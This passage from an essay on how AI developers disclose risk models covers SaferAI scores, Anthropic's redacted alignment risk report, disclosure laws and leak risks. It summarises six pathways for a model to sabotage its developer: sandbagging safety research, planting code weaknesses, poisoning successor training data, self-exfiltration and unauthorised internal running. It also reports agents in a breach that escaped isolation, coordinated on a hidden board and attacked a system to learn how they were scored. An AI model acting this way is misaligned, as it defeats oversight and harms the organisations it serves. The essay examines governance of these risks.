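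A separate criterion covers sharing information with other companies and government bodies. Anthropic and G42 score 90% on it and Amazon 75%, while OpenAI and Microsoft score 10%. Meta scores only 25%, although it is one of the two leaders on publication. So in their stated policies, some companies favour the public tier and others the private ones.

These scores cover written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. SaferAI notes that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, despite a commitment to share test results. A company can also be open about dangers without doing much to address them, and xAI has the lowest score, 5%, for its measures to reduce risk. SaferAI isn't neutral on whether companies should publish risk models, since it develops methods for making them, and it also helped G42 write its policy. But it publishes its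 reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

### Anthropic's redactions and the people who review them

The assessment used Anthropic's policy from May 2025. Under a later version, the company publishes risk reports. One of these, *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), considers whether Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, might act in ways that lead to serious harm. It concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

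The public version describes in some detail how an AI system that an organisation relies on heavily could use its access to tamper with that organisation's work or decisions. Anthropic examines six pathways, including ones in which the model deliberately does poor safety research, hides weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, corrupts those models' training data, copies itself out of the company, or keeps running inside it without permission. The company also makes the unflattering admission that it found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security while developing the model.

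Anthropic redacted text that it expected to make misuse more likely, and text that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify publishing them. An internal "Stress-Testing Team" and the company's technical staff can see the full text, and Anthropic says some outside reviewers will too. It asks all reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

This check could catch a cut that makes the company's argument look stronger than it is. For example, Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview probably has no dangerous goals, partly because earlier models showed no sign of any and the company developed this one in a broadly similar way. In a footnote to this argument, Anthropic says it removed some content to protect its intellectual property. The missing text might be a dull technical detail, or it might describe a difference between the models that weakens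 the argument. A reviewer with both versions could tell which it is, though the public can't.

Reviewers might also notice something the company should have removed but didn't, depending on their expertise. A specialist in training AI systems, for example, may not recognise a sentence that would help a criminal.

If an employee left an alarming test out of the full report, a review of redactions wouldn't reveal it, because the public and private versions would match. Technical staff might know about the test, but they have jobs and often company shares to protect. Outsiders know mostly what the company shows them. A review of redactions also doesn't correct mistakes in the published text. Three days after releasing the report, Anthropic clarified a passage in the public version, saying that its testers had attacked one important part of a monitoring system and not the whole system.

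Reviewers can comment, but the report's introduction doesn't give them the power to restore removed text. A reviewer who objects to a cut can't easily explain why in public without revealing what was removed. She could still publish a short verdict, such as that she had read 30 redactions and thought four of them protected only the company's image. Her verdict would be most convincing if she didn't need the company's permission to publish it. None of the 12 policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* included a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

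### The reports on the Hugging Face breach

Companies also have to decide what to disclose after something goes wrong. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test scored them.

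These facts describe a causal pathway, and any company that runs large groups of agents can use them to check whether its own agents could set up such a board. They would not enable a reader to repeat the break-in, because an attacker would need the particular weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, which Hugging Face, but not the public, had to know about immediately.

A scheme run by developers can't warn anybody about incidents the developers haven't noticed, so victims need a way to report them too. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

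### What the law requires

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose their safety policies. In the European Union, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which has its own disclosure rules.

| Rule | What the company must disclose | Grounds for withholding text from the public |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, which also covers the company's internal use of its models | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and other laws |
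| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents | In the bill passed in 2025: public safety, trade secrets, privacy and other laws |
| The EU code of practice | The framework to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Keeping safety measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |

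New York has since amended the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU code comes closest to formal tiers, because the regulator gets the full document and the public gets a summary. California relies more on publication, but a company that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The company must also keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later compare the two versions.

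All three rules let companies withhold commercial information as well as dangerous information. This is understandable, since few companies would willingly tell rivals how they train their models, but it means a redaction doesn't show that the missing text was dangerous. California's requirement to give reasons at least lets readers see how often a company relies on trade secrets.

SB 53 may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, but it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to test its models every three months than a promise to test them "as appropriate". Safe harbours for disclosing risks wouldn't solve this problem, because the fine is for breaking a promise, not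 for revealing a danger.

### How companies can hide embarrassment

A blacked-out passage shows readers that something is missing, but a company that wants to avoid embarrassment can write a vaguer sentence instead. Reviewers who examine only the redactions will miss what was left out.

SaferAI compared two versions of Google DeepMind's safety policy and found the newer one less specific in places. The older version named three councils involved in safety decisions, while the newer one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The older version also gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially speeding up AI research, and the newer one gives no figure. There may be good reasons for these changes, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that outsiders can't easily distinguish an improvement from a weakened commitment unless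 the company lists and explains its changes. Requiring such a list would add little work and wouldn't reveal any dangerous details.

### How leaks defeat tiers

Every person who receives the full version of a risk model could leak it or lose it to a thief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

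1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 0.18

or 18%. Over five years it is 63%. With 200 recipients, it is 87% in the first year alone. Sharing with more experts brings more criticism and better defences, but it also shortens the time for which the information is likely to stay private.

A leaked unredacted document may be more useful to an attacker than the same facts scattered across the internet, because the attacker can compare it with the public version and see which passages the company thought most dangerous. Recipients can reduce this risk by reading the text on the company's own computers, or by seeing only the parts they need.

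An attacker may not need a leak to get the withheld details. Esvelt's experiment with mirror life suggested that a skilled person could get much of a missing pathway by questioning a chatbot carefully. Tiered disclosure is therefore most valuable when defenders need only a few weeks or months, for example to patch software, and is much less reliable when a danger will have no remedy for ten years.

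### Harms that begin with the public version

Tiered disclosure is meant to tell the public that a danger exists while keeping the details secret. Even if the details never leak, knowing about the danger can encourage a race, an attack on a developer or extortion threats.

Sharing risk models privately could make an AI race worse. A government that receives detailed estimates of what the best AI systems can do may use them to plan its defences, or it may decide to build a more powerful system of its own. Officials' security clearances indicate that they can probably keep the estimates secret, but not which of these responses they will choose.

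Redacting details that people could misuse doesn't keep descriptions of misaligned AI out of training data. The six pathways in Anthropic's report are now public, and later models might learn from them. Anthropic could ask other developers to exclude the report from their training data, but that is a separate decision from which details to withhold from human readers.

For these harms, the wording of the general claim and who makes it matter more than which details the author removes. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models into one assessment. A similar body for AI could state the danger without advertising its own product. But participants also noted that the panel's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates,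 and that it has tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI companies and the governments that support them would have similar reasons to want a reassuring answer.
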